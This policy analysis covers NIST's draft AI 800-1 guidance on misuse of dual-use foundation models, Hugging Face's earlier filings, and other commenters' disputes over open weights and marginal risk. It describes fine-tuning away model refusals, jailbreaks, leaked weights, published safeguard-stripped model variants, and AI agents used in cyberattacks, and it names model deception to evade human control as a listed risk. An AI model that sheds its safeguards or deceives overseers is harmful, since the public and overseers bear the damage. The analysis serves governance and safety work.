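# Hugging Face's 2024 Comments on NIST's Draft Guidance on Misuse of Foundation Models (NIST AI 800-1)

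## What the July 2024 draft asked of model developers

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a set of draft guidelines on how developers of powerful AI models can keep people from deliberately using those models to cause harm. It was written by the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AISI released the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took public comments until 9 September. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models for download, submitted a comment objecting to parts of the draft and proposing changes.

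Hugging Face had a large stake in the guidance. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the company, call its Model Hub the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately and alter its behaviour by training it a little further (fine-tuning). Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own website or programming interface (API), so the developer can see requests and refuse them.

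The guidelines stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on testing and managing the safety of AI models, especially "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). To meet the order's definition of that term, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order lists as examples helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.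 A model that meets these conditions counts even if it has safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities.

The order also required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but that was a separate scheme. In *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, NIST described the contents of NIST AI 800-1 as "voluntary best practices". In the notice that opened the comment period, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), AISI asked the public five optional questions, including how the guidance could better reflect the way misuse risk differs with the form of release, and how it could help developers and their supply-chain partners work together. With these two questions, AISI more or less invited the kind of comment that Hugging Face sent.

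Marginal risk, a term used throughout the dispute, is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, tools or information. A model that gives a would-be attacker a recipe already available through a search engine adds little marginal risk, however alarming the output looks. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk the critical question about open models and found the evidence on it quite limited. A few months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing it, but still judged the research insufficient to say how much open models add to dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

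### Whom the draft addressed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) mainly for initial developers, the organisations that first train a foundation model. AISI reasoned that they do the most to determine how a model becomes available, what it can do and what safeguards it has. Cloud companies that lead a model's deployment share some of that responsibility. Downstream developers, who adapt a released model or build it into a product, also have a role, but the document does not focus on them or on outside evaluators, civil society and government agencies.

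This reasoning is persuasive for closed models and for open-weight models before release. It weakens once the weights are released, because other people can then change both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. The one decision that only the initial developer can make is whether to publish the weights.

The draft covers only deliberate misuse, not bias, false output or accidents. Misuse here includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Including these is a little odd given the order's size condition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, pointed out the same month in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that people make such images with open-weight models well below 10 billion parameters. AISI acknowledged in a note that many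 smaller, specialised models can also do harm.

### The seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set out seven objectives, with 21 practices under them. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out and a list of documents that would show whether a developer had done so.

Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse, starting before the model exists. The developer draws up threat profiles, each naming a dangerous capability, an actor who might want it and what that actor could do with it. The developer then estimates the damage if the actor succeeded, and forecasts the planned model's abilities from those of similar models. Recommendation 1.2.1 already includes the idea of marginal risk, though not the term. Under it, the developer assesses how much the model would increase the scale, lower the cost or improve the effectiveness of an attack "compared to alternative resources that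 are available to that actor", such as other models and digital tools.

Under Objective 2, the developer decides how much misuse risk is unacceptable, taking benefits into account, and plans how to stay below that level. Objective 3 deals with theft of the model. Under Objective 4, the developer measures misuse risk, first by testing the model's capabilities and then by using red teams, who try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. Objective 5 makes wider access depend on the results. Objective 6 asks the developer, after deployment, to watch for misuse and respond to it, protect employees who report problems, promise not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith, and pay rewards for the flaws they find. Objective 7 asks the developer to publish reports, disclose information to independent parties who can hold it accountable, and report to databases of AI incidents.

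The comparison in 1.2.1 affects the release decision indirectly. It informs the impact assessment, which informs the threshold in Objective 2, and that threshold determines whether the model can be deployed under Objective 5. Because each organisation sets its own threshold, two careful developers could make the same measurements and reach opposite decisions about release.

AISI acknowledged that some of the measurements are unreliable. The difficulties it listed include the unclear link between a measured capability and real-world harm, the lack of good methods for testing safeguards, and the scarcity of people who know enough about subjects such as biological weapons to judge the risk. It also wrote that a given practice "may not be appropriate for all contexts" and that developers could substitute others. A developer that does so can show its reasoning by documenting the substitute in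 similar detail and explaining why it works at least as well. Because of this paperwork, a company with a compliance department will find the option easier to use than a laboratory of ten people will.

### What the draft had to say about open weights

The draft discusses open-weight models in passages scattered across its objectives and an appendix, rather than in a dedicated section.

In Objective 3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to protect models against theft "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk". It also told them not to build a model that relies on confidentiality until they have dealt with the risk of theft. Most of the objective therefore doesn't apply to a model that is safe enough to release openly, because its safety doesn't depend on confidentiality. This is hard to apply in advance, since a developer may not know which kind of model it has until it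 has trained and tested it.

Objective 5 bears most directly on open weights. AISI asked developers to deploy a model, whether through an API or by releasing its weights, only when misuse risk is adequately managed and, at minimum, within the organisation's own tolerance. Recommendation 5.1.2 adds that sharing weights "can significantly limit options" to monitor for and respond to misuse. Under Practice 5.3, the developer may proceed with, modify, delay or cancel the deployment, and should consider leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release. A developer that publishes weights has to get this margin right the first time, because it cannot tighten access later as it could with an API.

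Two recommendations address what developers should do after releasing a model's weights. In 6.1.6, AISI advised them to consider "mechanisms other than" the usual monitoring to spot patterns of malicious behaviour, but gave no example. In 6.2.3, it advised them to plan how cases of misuse will inform their future development and deployment decisions. Both are sensible, but neither does anything about the model already in circulation. In 6.1.4, AISI also advised developers to ask third-party distribution channels, such as Hugging Face, to monitor for misuse and regularly share what they learn. These hosts can see who uploads and downloads a file, but not what someone does with the model on a private machine.

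Some of the safeguards in the draft's appendix remain in place after a developer publishes a model's weights. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests both shape the weights themselves. AISI also mentioned training methods that make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. Other safeguards, such as blocking suspicious requests, suspending users and rolling back to an earlier version, require the developer to control access to the model. AISI noted in endnote 48 that these lose much of their effect once an attacker has the weights. It added that developers should weigh limits on access against the benefits of openness for innovation and research, including safety research.

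### A hypothetical university release

Suppose a university group trains a text model with 30 billion parameters and wants to post the weights on Hugging Face.

The group cannot be sure the guidelines apply until it tests the model, which is large enough to meet the order's definition but must also have dangerous capabilities. It therefore has to carry out part of Objectives 1 and 4 just to find out. The order's compulsory reporting is much less likely to apply. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, a model of this size would need about 550 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

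| AISI's recommendation | Before release | After release | What the group may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles and comparison with an attacker's alternatives (1.1, 1.2) | Possible | Useful mainly for the next model | Knowledge of weapons and of attackers |
| Capability tests (4.1) | Possible, cheap tests first | Possible | Money for the costlier tests |
| Independent red team (4.2) | Possible | Possible, but too late to hold the weights back | Fees and outside experts |
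| Data filtering and refusal training (5.2, Appendix B) | Possible | Only in a new version, while old copies remain | Computing time |
| Delaying, limiting or cancelling release (5.3) | Possible | Impossible | Nothing |
| Monitoring use and cutting off access (6.1.1–6.1.3, 6.2.2) | Possible during a trial on the group's own servers | Impossible for downloaded copies | Staff to run the trial |
| Disclosure policy, safe harbour for researchers, incident reports (6.4, 7.3) | Possible | Possible | Some staff time |
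| Rewards for finding flaws (6.5) | Possible | Possible | Prize money |

The group's cheapest option is recommendation 4.1.2, which lets a developer compare its model with a "proxy model", an existing model whose misuse risks are already known. If the two perform similarly across a broad range of evaluations, the older results may be good enough for the new model. This could save most of the expense for a 30-billion-parameter model that resembles several others. If the comparison is inconclusive or worrying, the group has to run its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

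A developer with a small budget is likely to run out of money at the red-teaming stage. To support a judgement that attackers probably could not misuse a model, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted an adequately resourced external team, free of conflicting incentives, to try to misuse it and fail. It also asked developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have. For an open-weight model, that means giving the team the weights and letting it fine-tune them, which makes the test much harder to pass than if the team could only use a chat window. AISI recognised that developers may lack the necessary experts or staff, but it offered small organisations no lighter option beyond the general freedom to substitute other practices.

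Suppose that three months after release, someone fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests and posts the result. The developer of a closed model could close the account and withdraw the altered version. The university group can ask Hugging Face to take the copy down, but, as NTIA observed, people who have already downloaded weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI, for example, had released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The group can still report the incident and build its next model differently, but it would have had to take almost any other measure before the upload.

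### NTIA's report of the same week

On 30 July 2024, four days after AISI released its draft, NTIA (2024) announced the report on open weights that Executive Order 14110 had also called for. AISI advised developers, while NTIA advised the president on whether the government should restrict the publication of weights.

NTIA used a marginal-risk test with three conditions to decide which risks should count. The risk must be greater for models with widely available weights than for closed models. It must also be greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models and for technologies such as search engines. Finally, it must come from future releases and add to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation, since no policy can recall those.

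NTIA's test for marginal risk is narrower than AISI's recommendation 1.2.1, which compares a model with whatever else the attacker could use. If open and closed models gave attackers the same new capability, and nothing else provided it, that capability would be a serious added risk under 1.2.1. NTIA would not count it as marginal risk, because closed models would still provide it if open weights were restricted. Each baseline suits its purpose, but people who argue about "marginal risk" without naming the baseline can easily misunderstand each other. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

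A comparison made on release day also doesn't stay valid. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, as an example. If a model is still open to jailbreaks (tricks that get around its safeguards), stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". It judged that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks and benefits, check it against set thresholds, and keep the option of restricting some future models. It acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding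 a model back might arrive only after its release.

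## What Hugging Face objected to and proposed

A search found the title and date of Hugging Face's comment but not its text, so this section cannot describe its objections, its reasons or the changes it requested. Hugging Face lists the comment, dated September 2024, among its public policy papers. A later version of the list, updated through March 2026, shows no other submission on NIST AI 800-1.

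Two filings from earlier in 2024 show how Hugging Face approached the same problems. In March it answered NTIA's questions about models with widely available weights, before NTIA published its report in July. In June it commented on NIST AI 600-1, a generative AI companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That document covers privacy, false output and energy use as well as misuse. Both filings predate AISI's draft, so the September comment may have taken different positions.

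### When open weights add risk

In March, Hugging Face argued that most risks of open-weight models resemble those of other software and depend just as much on context. It listed three conditions under which any model, open or closed, increases risk: the model introduces a new kind of attack, it lowers the overall cost of attacking, and the attackers could not build a tailored model themselves.

It then gave three further conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API:

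- The attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious content as malicious.
- The API's safeguards withstand basic evasion, such as jailbreaks.

Good safeguards appear on a list of things that make open models riskier because an API is only safer to the extent that its operator can catch misuse. For example, a bank or a fraudster might request a polite email asking a customer to confirm an account number, and a filter that reads only the text can't tell which of them sent the request. The API offers little protection against this kind of misuse, so publishing the weights adds little risk. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is much easier to recognise. If the API reliably refuses it, but anyone can fine-tune the open model until it answers, the open release adds a real risk.

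The test therefore counts most heavily against open weights when the misuse involves weapons, which is also what governments worry about most. It has two weaknesses. First, an API operator can keep records, limit the number of requests and close accounts, which may deter people even when no single request looks suspicious. Second, the result changes over time, because open models become riskier by comparison as closed developers get better at blocking jailbreaks, even if the open models stay the same.

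The company's view of weapons risk is therefore important to its case. In June, Hugging Face judged the realistic threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks to be low with the technology of the time, because attackers also need materials and laboratory skill. It cited studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. Both compared people who planned biological attacks using a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

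That was reasonable evidence about 2023 models, but it doesn't apply to later ones without new tests. The argument about materials and skill also depends on the attacker. A model adds little for someone with no laboratory, but possibly much more for someone who has one and lacks a particular piece of knowledge. Hugging Face itself supported more empirical research on realistic threat scenarios, regular monitoring of how people use models, and scanning of training data and outputs for dangerous information.

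Hugging Face argued in March that state attackers do not need open-weight models, since governments would probably prefer to build their own. It added that models with realistic output are expensive to run, often more so than human labour or a narrower system, and cited research on the cost of propaganda. The argument about states seems stronger for rich states than for poor ones. The argument about cost was bound to date quickly because it depends on prices.

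### Scale and delay

Hugging Face also warned NTIA against treating closed models as the safe baseline. A closed product can reach so many people that it does more total harm than an open model, even if its operator controls misuse better. Suppose a free chatbot has 100 million users and one in 100,000 succeeds in misusing it, for a total of 1,000 people. An open model with 100,000 users and a misuse rate a hundred times higher would be misused by 100. This is a good reason to hold large closed services to a high standard, but a much weaker reason to publish any given model's weights, because that decision depends on comparing the effects of releasing and not releasing the same model.

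Hugging Face also argued that capabilities do not stay closed for long, because a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2021, and in 2022 Meta and the research collaboration BigScience released the weights of similar models, OPT and BLOOM. The company also cited a report that the software firm Databricks had trained a competitive model for about $10 million, and concluded that cost and trade secrets were unlikely to limit the best models to a few developers.

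If that is right, a developer that withholds its weights mostly gains time. Hugging Face's own reasoning suggests that this time can be useful. It argued in the same filing that when new applications arrive gradually, people can identify problems and understand the effects earlier. It was mainly criticizing closed products that companies develop in private and then distribute rapidly, but an open release can also spread a new capability very fast.

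### Who would act, and when

The AISI draft placed most of the work on the initial developer, while Hugging Face spread it more widely in its March and June filings. The table lists each measure from both filings with its main limit.

| Who | Before or at release | After release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial developer | Keep harmful material out of training data; document the model's data, tests and intended scope | Update the documentation; disclose flaws | Must still judge whether the model is safe enough to publish |
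| Hosting platform | Offer restricted access and content labels | Add warnings, steer users to safer models, restrict or remove a model | Cannot reach private copies or torrents |
| Independent gatekeeper | Grant access for specific research and development projects | Admit further projects | A recipient may leak the weights |
| Outside researchers | Question design choices while an open project is under way | Test the model and report flaws | Need time, money and enough access |
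| Organisations that adopt a model | Check the documentation | Keep an inventory of the open systems they use | Shows where a model is in use, not who misuses it |
| Users | Accept terms of service | Answer for what they make and share | Hard to enforce against anonymous users |

Hugging Face put more weight on "safety by design" than on any other measure for developers. This means building safety in from the start instead of blocking bad output later. In March, the company gave the example of StarCoder 2, an open model for writing code, whose developers removed known malware from the training data to make the model harder to adapt for misuse. It also mentioned research on securing models at the level of the weights, and suggested limiting access to the datasets needed to fine-tune a model for harm.

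Removing malware from the training data makes an attacker's job harder, but the attacker can put some back through fine-tuning. Limiting access to harmful datasets helps when the attacker needs a large specialised collection, but much less when the attacker only wants to stop a model from refusing, because a small set of examples written by the attacker can be enough for that.

In June, Hugging Face also warned that overzealous filtering of "unsafe" content had reduced the diversity of what language and image models produce, and could erase minorities from their output. This is compatible with the StarCoder 2 example, because known malware is a narrower category than "unsafe" content. The company preferred detailed measurement of data quality before training. It considered red-teaming useful, but wanted it alongside impact assessments, external audits and consultation with the people most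 likely to be harmed.

### What a platform can do

Hugging Face, which runs a hosting platform, gave such platforms a bigger part in its March filing than AISI's draft did. It distinguished models designed for harm, such as harassing people or making intimate images without consent, from models with both good and bad uses. It compared the harmful models to malware and said that platforms moderate them under their content policies. It asked for explicit guidance on categories of misuse and suggested learning from how platforms already deal with cybersecurity threats.

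The comparison with malware works well in extreme cases. A platform can remove a model whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, much as a software host removes a virus. A general-purpose model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests is a harder case. Most of what it does is harmless, and researchers may have good reasons to study it, but an attacker would also look for such a model. The platform needs a rule for how much added danger is too much, and the comparison doesn't provide one. Hugging Face also acknowledged that model-sharing platforms' rules apply to models, not to each use of them.

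When a new risk comes to light after a model's release, a platform can first attach a warning, then point users to a safer model, then restrict access, and finally take the model down. According to Hugging Face, removal can drastically reduce a model's availability. The company contrasted this with closed products, whose owners may be reluctant to withdraw a model once a commercial service depends on it. The contrast in incentives is fair, but downloaded copies stay in circulation after a platform removes a model. Removal is probably more effective against casual users, who take whatever is easiest to find, than against determined attackers.

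Hugging Face said that updating or removing models shared by torrent would often depend on other communication channels and on action where people deploy the model. People could therefore still misuse these models. Strict rules on one platform may also push some developers towards torrents, where a model can circulate without warnings or documentation, though the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

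### Access between closed and open

Hugging Face's most concrete alternative to a choice between an API and open publication was gating, in which people must apply before they can download the weights. The company distinguished the breadth of access (how many different kinds of people can study a model) from its scale (how many people use it). An independent organisation could give the weights to researchers with specific, well-motivated projects, including critics with no ties to the developer, which would allow broad scrutiny of the model without making it available to everyone.

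Gated release seems a sensible first stage for a developer unsure about a model's risks. Outside experts could fine-tune the model and try to misuse it while the developer can still decide against full release. But gating relies on every recipient keeping the weights private. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved applicants in February 2023, and the weights leaked as a torrent within about a week. Developers would therefore have to choose recipients carefully, and for the most dangerous models it might be better to have researchers work on a controlled server.

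### Reporting flaws

The June filing has a more developed proposal for handling problems once someone finds them. Hugging Face recommended that NIST "mandate" that developers document a model's intended scope and capabilities, although NIST's guidance was voluntary. Any departure from that documentation would count as a flaw, which the developer should report openly and address. The company also asked for structured ways to report harm, secure processes for disclosing incidents and vulnerabilities, and common standards for documenting all of this.

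Suppose a laboratory publishes a model for summarising medical papers, and an outside researcher finds that it will also give detailed help with growing a pathogen. Under this proposal, the researcher has clear grounds to report the behaviour because it is outside the model's stated scope, and the laboratory has a clear duty to respond. The proposal works less well for general-purpose models. If a model's documented uses include writing emails, a convincing fraudulent email is within scope, so it would not count as a fault under the proposal.

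Open weights also complicate disclosure. In ordinary software, a researcher often reports a flaw privately, and it becomes public only after the developer issues a fix. Old copies of a released model stay vulnerable, so publishing the details may help attackers more than defenders. But keeping them secret leaves downstream developers unaware that they should switch to a fixed version. Secure reporting to the developer is a good start, but it doesn't settle what to publish or when.

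### Small and collaborative projects

Hugging Face told NTIA that training a foundation model had become so expensive that many researchers outside well-resourced companies depended on others to share the weights. It also said that open projects that address legal and ethical concerns in advance necessarily take longer to release their models than developers who wait for problems to appear. Its main example of careful collaborative work was BigScience, including its work on the sources of training data.

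These are good reasons to value small groups, both as developers and as reviewers of other developers' models, but they don't settle how much testing a small group should have to do before it publishes its own model. The company's emphasis on documentation and community review would keep costs down, since outsiders can do some of the checking. But volunteers tend to examine what interests them, and few have the expertise to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. For the most serious risks, a small developer would probably still need a funded evaluator to examine the model before the weights are released.

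## Where other commenters agreed and disagreed about open weights

Several other organisations sent AISI comments on the first draft in September 2024. Almost all welcomed guidance on misuse in some form. They disagreed about who should do the work, what to compare a new model's risk with, and how sure a developer must be before publishing weights.

### Who should do the work

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, thought AISI had put too much responsibility on the initial developer. Its comment describes how an organisation turns an existing language model into a product by picking a use, selecting a model, collecting data, adapting the model, evaluating the risks, and then deploying and monitoring the result. Most of this happens after the initial developer has finished, and each step can add or reduce risk. The risk also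 depends on the setting, since summarising a restaurant's lunch options is different from summarising potential terrorist threats. The coalition asked AISI either to cover everyone involved or to limit the developer's duties to risks that the developer is uniquely placed to reduce.

This argument works best when the person misusing the model goes through somebody else's product. A company that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model can see requests, block them and close accounts. But when an attacker downloads the weights and runs them privately, there is no separate deployer to take on the duty. The only protections then are what the initial developer did before release and the target's own defences.

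The AI Alliance seems to have accepted much of this. It wanted AISI to recommend that developers of open models red-team them for misuse and fine-tune them appropriately before release, and that they provide safety tools for people who build on them. It also supported rewards for finding flaws. It objected mostly to Objectives 5 and 6, which it read as asking developers to monitor a model's use and withdraw access after release. AISI had included exceptions for widely available weights in those objectives, but these gave developers little guidance.

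Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that AISI had assumed a single organisation that trains a series of models, learns from each and controls access to them. Open projects may have many contributors, and other people copy, modify and combine what they produce. Mozilla asked AISI to specify which actors each practice applies to, and to scale the requirements to a project's size or impact. It acknowledged that lighter requirements might add some risk, but preferred that to alienating small developers.

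Mozilla also pointed out that some open projects keep their code and weights public throughout development. These projects have no single moment of deployment at which to apply Objective 5. This is a gap in the draft, but it seems to call for earlier checks rather than fewer. A project that publishes a partly trained copy of its model every week would have to test each copy that might be dangerous well before any official launch.

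Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a breach of the model's licence or terms of service. This suggestion is less convincing, because a developer could then ensure that no use counted as misuse by writing a licence that forbids nothing.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) giving their own views, thought the focus should stay on foundation model developers. They wanted these developers to do more about what happens downstream, including considering before each deployment whether to restrict how others can adjust the model. A developer can enforce such a restriction through an API, but must rely mostly on the licence once the weights are public.

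In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), researchers supported the draft and asked AISI to write similar guidance for other actors in the supply chain. They reasoned that developers can help with many risks but are not always best placed to reduce them. This looks like the most practical answer to the AI Alliance, since it adds guidance for others without removing any duty that only the initial developer can perform.

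Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) argued that many of the best defences lie outside the supply chain, at the "attack surface", the place where an attack lands. For disinformation that is usually a social media platform, and for hacking it may be the software that runs critical infrastructure. A developer could give the maintainers of that software early access to its model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. These repairs help whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model, but maintainers need the time and staff to make them.

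### What to compare the risk with

The AI Alliance, Mozilla, Stanford, Princeton and the software industry's trade association, SIIA (2024), all asked AISI to use the concept of marginal risk or give it more emphasis. SIIA added that several practices may need a different approach for open models. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, called the draft's risk-assessment model overly restrictive.

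The harshest criticism came from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) accused NIST of ignoring marginal risk and the benefits of openness, and called Practices 5.1 to 5.3 "flatly hostile" to open-source models. Jung conceded that Practices 1.3 and 4.1 compare a new model with existing ones, but wrote that the draft mentions weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page.

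Jung's claim is wrong, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed potential benefits in Objective 2 among the factors that determine an acceptable level of risk. Under Practice 2.1, it told developers to weigh benefits against misuse risks when setting thresholds, and to revise those thresholds if the expected benefits grow. Jung also did not address recommendation 1.2.1, the closest thing in the draft to a marginal-risk test.

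A narrower version of the complaint is valid. Practices 5.1 to 5.3, which cover the release decision, discuss risk but do not mention benefits. Practice 2.1 also leaves open whether a model's benefits include the benefits of publishing its weights. For example, a hospital might be able to run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, but be unable to use the same model through an API. It is therefore unclear whether the developer should tolerate more misuse risk for the open release because of that benefit. AISI came close to addressing this question only in the endnote that Jung cited.

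Jung proposed separate guidance for open and closed models or, failing that, a clear statement of which practices apply to each. The second option seems better because a developer may offer a model through an API for some months and then publish the weights. Under separate guidance, it would have to switch from one set of guidelines to the other.

Supporters of marginal risk mostly did not address how small increases in risk can add up. Princeton CITP counted models already released as part of the baseline, and advised developers to update their assessments as more capable open models appear. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with the best open model available, and each new release raises the rate by one percentage point. No single release adds much, but after ten of them the rate is 15%. A developer who compared each release only with the latest open model would approve all ten.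 Princeton also asked for comparisons with methods that do not use AI, which partly addresses the problem because that baseline changes more slowly.

The comparison also needs results that other people can check. Stanford HAI cited a May 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers ran externally reproducible evaluations for intentional harm. It also cited a study in which changing a prompt's formatting shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. If two laboratories format their questions differently, the gap between their models' scores may come from the formatting. Stanford asked AISI to list what developers should report, such as prompts, settings and evaluation code.

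Mozilla observed that developers can use the draft's proxy-model shortcut only if other developers publish their results. This matters especially for small developers, who would gain most from the shortcut.

### How much caution before release

Stanford HAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that tests can miss things a model can do. Stanford HAI wanted developers to treat test performance as a lower bound, since people often discover better ways to use a model after its release. It still asked AISI to affirm that the guidelines should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". MIRI (2024), by contrast, argued that when a model is powerful and its abilities are uncertain, wide release may be inappropriate, and developers may need to deploy it in a way they can reverse, such as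 through an API rather than by publishing its weights.

Stanford and MIRI differ mainly on what to do when evidence of risk is missing. Stanford's default keeps speculative fears from limiting research and competition, and it suits the many models that resemble ones already available. MIRI's default is safer for a model well beyond anything tested before, because a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. But "powerful" has no agreed boundary, so a cautious developer could use MIRI's default to keep almost anything closed.

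MIRI also thought developers should not set their own risk thresholds unsupervised. It suggested numerical limits, such as at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deployment leads to over 1,000 deaths. It admitted that nobody has good methods for telling whether a model exceeds such a limit, so for the most severe risks it wanted an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

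Schuett and colleagues took a position between the two. They listed research, outside oversight and decentralised control among the benefits of open models, and irreversible release and removable safeguards among the dangers. They recommended that developers consider alternatives to open release, assess highly capable models more extensively before publishing them, and not publish a model more capable than all existing ones. They also wanted lighter practices for less capable models, such as those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the executive order's size condition, and that few if any posed serious risks.

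Two hypothetical models show where these four submissions disagree. One is better than any existing model, open or closed, at most tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws. The other is only as capable as models that people can already download.

| Submission | Model that surpasses all others | Model that matches existing open ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | No presumption in favour of release if tests show marginal risk | Publish |
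| Princeton CITP | Delay remains an option; give defenders early access | Publish, and help defenders prepare |
| Schuett and colleagues | Do not publish the weights | Publish if a risk assessment supports it |
| MIRI | Offer through an API, so that the developer can withdraw it | Depends on how powerful and how well understood it is |

The disagreement is much smaller for the second model, and most releases are of that kind.

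The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is mainly about models trained on biological data. It asks AISI to state that the guidance covers the largest of these models, and to have developers prioritize risks that could start a pandemic. Its main example is ESM3, a family of protein models whose developers removed virus-specific sequences from the small open version's training data. The centre called this commendable, but noted that it doesn't prevent others from fine-tuning the model on viral data. It also said that no public study had measured whether such models add to misuse risk.

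On open weights in general, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security only encouraged NIST to work with developers and weapons experts on protecting models, including open-weight ones, from modifications that give them dangerous biological abilities. It did not ask developers to keep weights closed. Its short list of priorities might even help small laboratories, which cannot test for every possible harm.

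### What happened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI put several of these ideas into practice when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that the company delayed the release for more testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it. An initial developer can therefore test a model for the worst case before release, as AISI had asked, and decide whether to release it based on marginal risk, though few university groups could afford to do the same.

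In an opinion article, Özcan and colleagues called OpenAI's standard a moving target that the company sets internally, without outside oversight. Within weeks, they wrote, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Any later developer who uses OpenAI's test can count those models as part of the baseline, whether or not anyone checked them properly.

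Since gpt-oss was released, people have published hundreds of versions of it with the safeguards removed, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced open models. This supports the warning by Schuett and colleagues that users can remove safety measures from open models. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because we can't tell from a count of files who uses them or for what. It also doesn't settle whether filtering the training data works better, because restoring knowledge that a model never learned is a different task from stopping it refusing.

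The gap between open and closed models has meanwhile narrowed. The British government's AI Security Institute tested cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of the institute's two methods used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as vulnerability research and cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On general capability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

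These figures support Hugging Face's argument that capabilities do not stay closed for long. They also mean that open developers have, on average, followed the rule proposed by Schuett and colleagues, whether or not they adopted it, because a model that trails the frontier is not more capable than all existing models. The rule gives defenders a few extra months, but it would permit the release of a very dangerous open model as long as a closed model already had the same capabilities.

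The figures do not rule out added risk from open release, because the same capability may be harder to misuse behind an API. Results on narrow tasks are also weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended network.

In November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen the increase since September. Attackers were using software originally designed for red-teaming, in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offered.

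This evidence supports Princeton's researchers, who had urged AISI to consider offensive agents and warned that attackers might gain as much from better tooling as from a new generation of models. The NCSC's emphasis on basic security also fits their case for strengthening targets. The evidence gives less support to MIRI's preference for APIs, since attackers were buying illicit access to closed models too. In Martin's account, the NCSC gave no breakdown between open models and illicit access to closed ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise would have happened without open weights.

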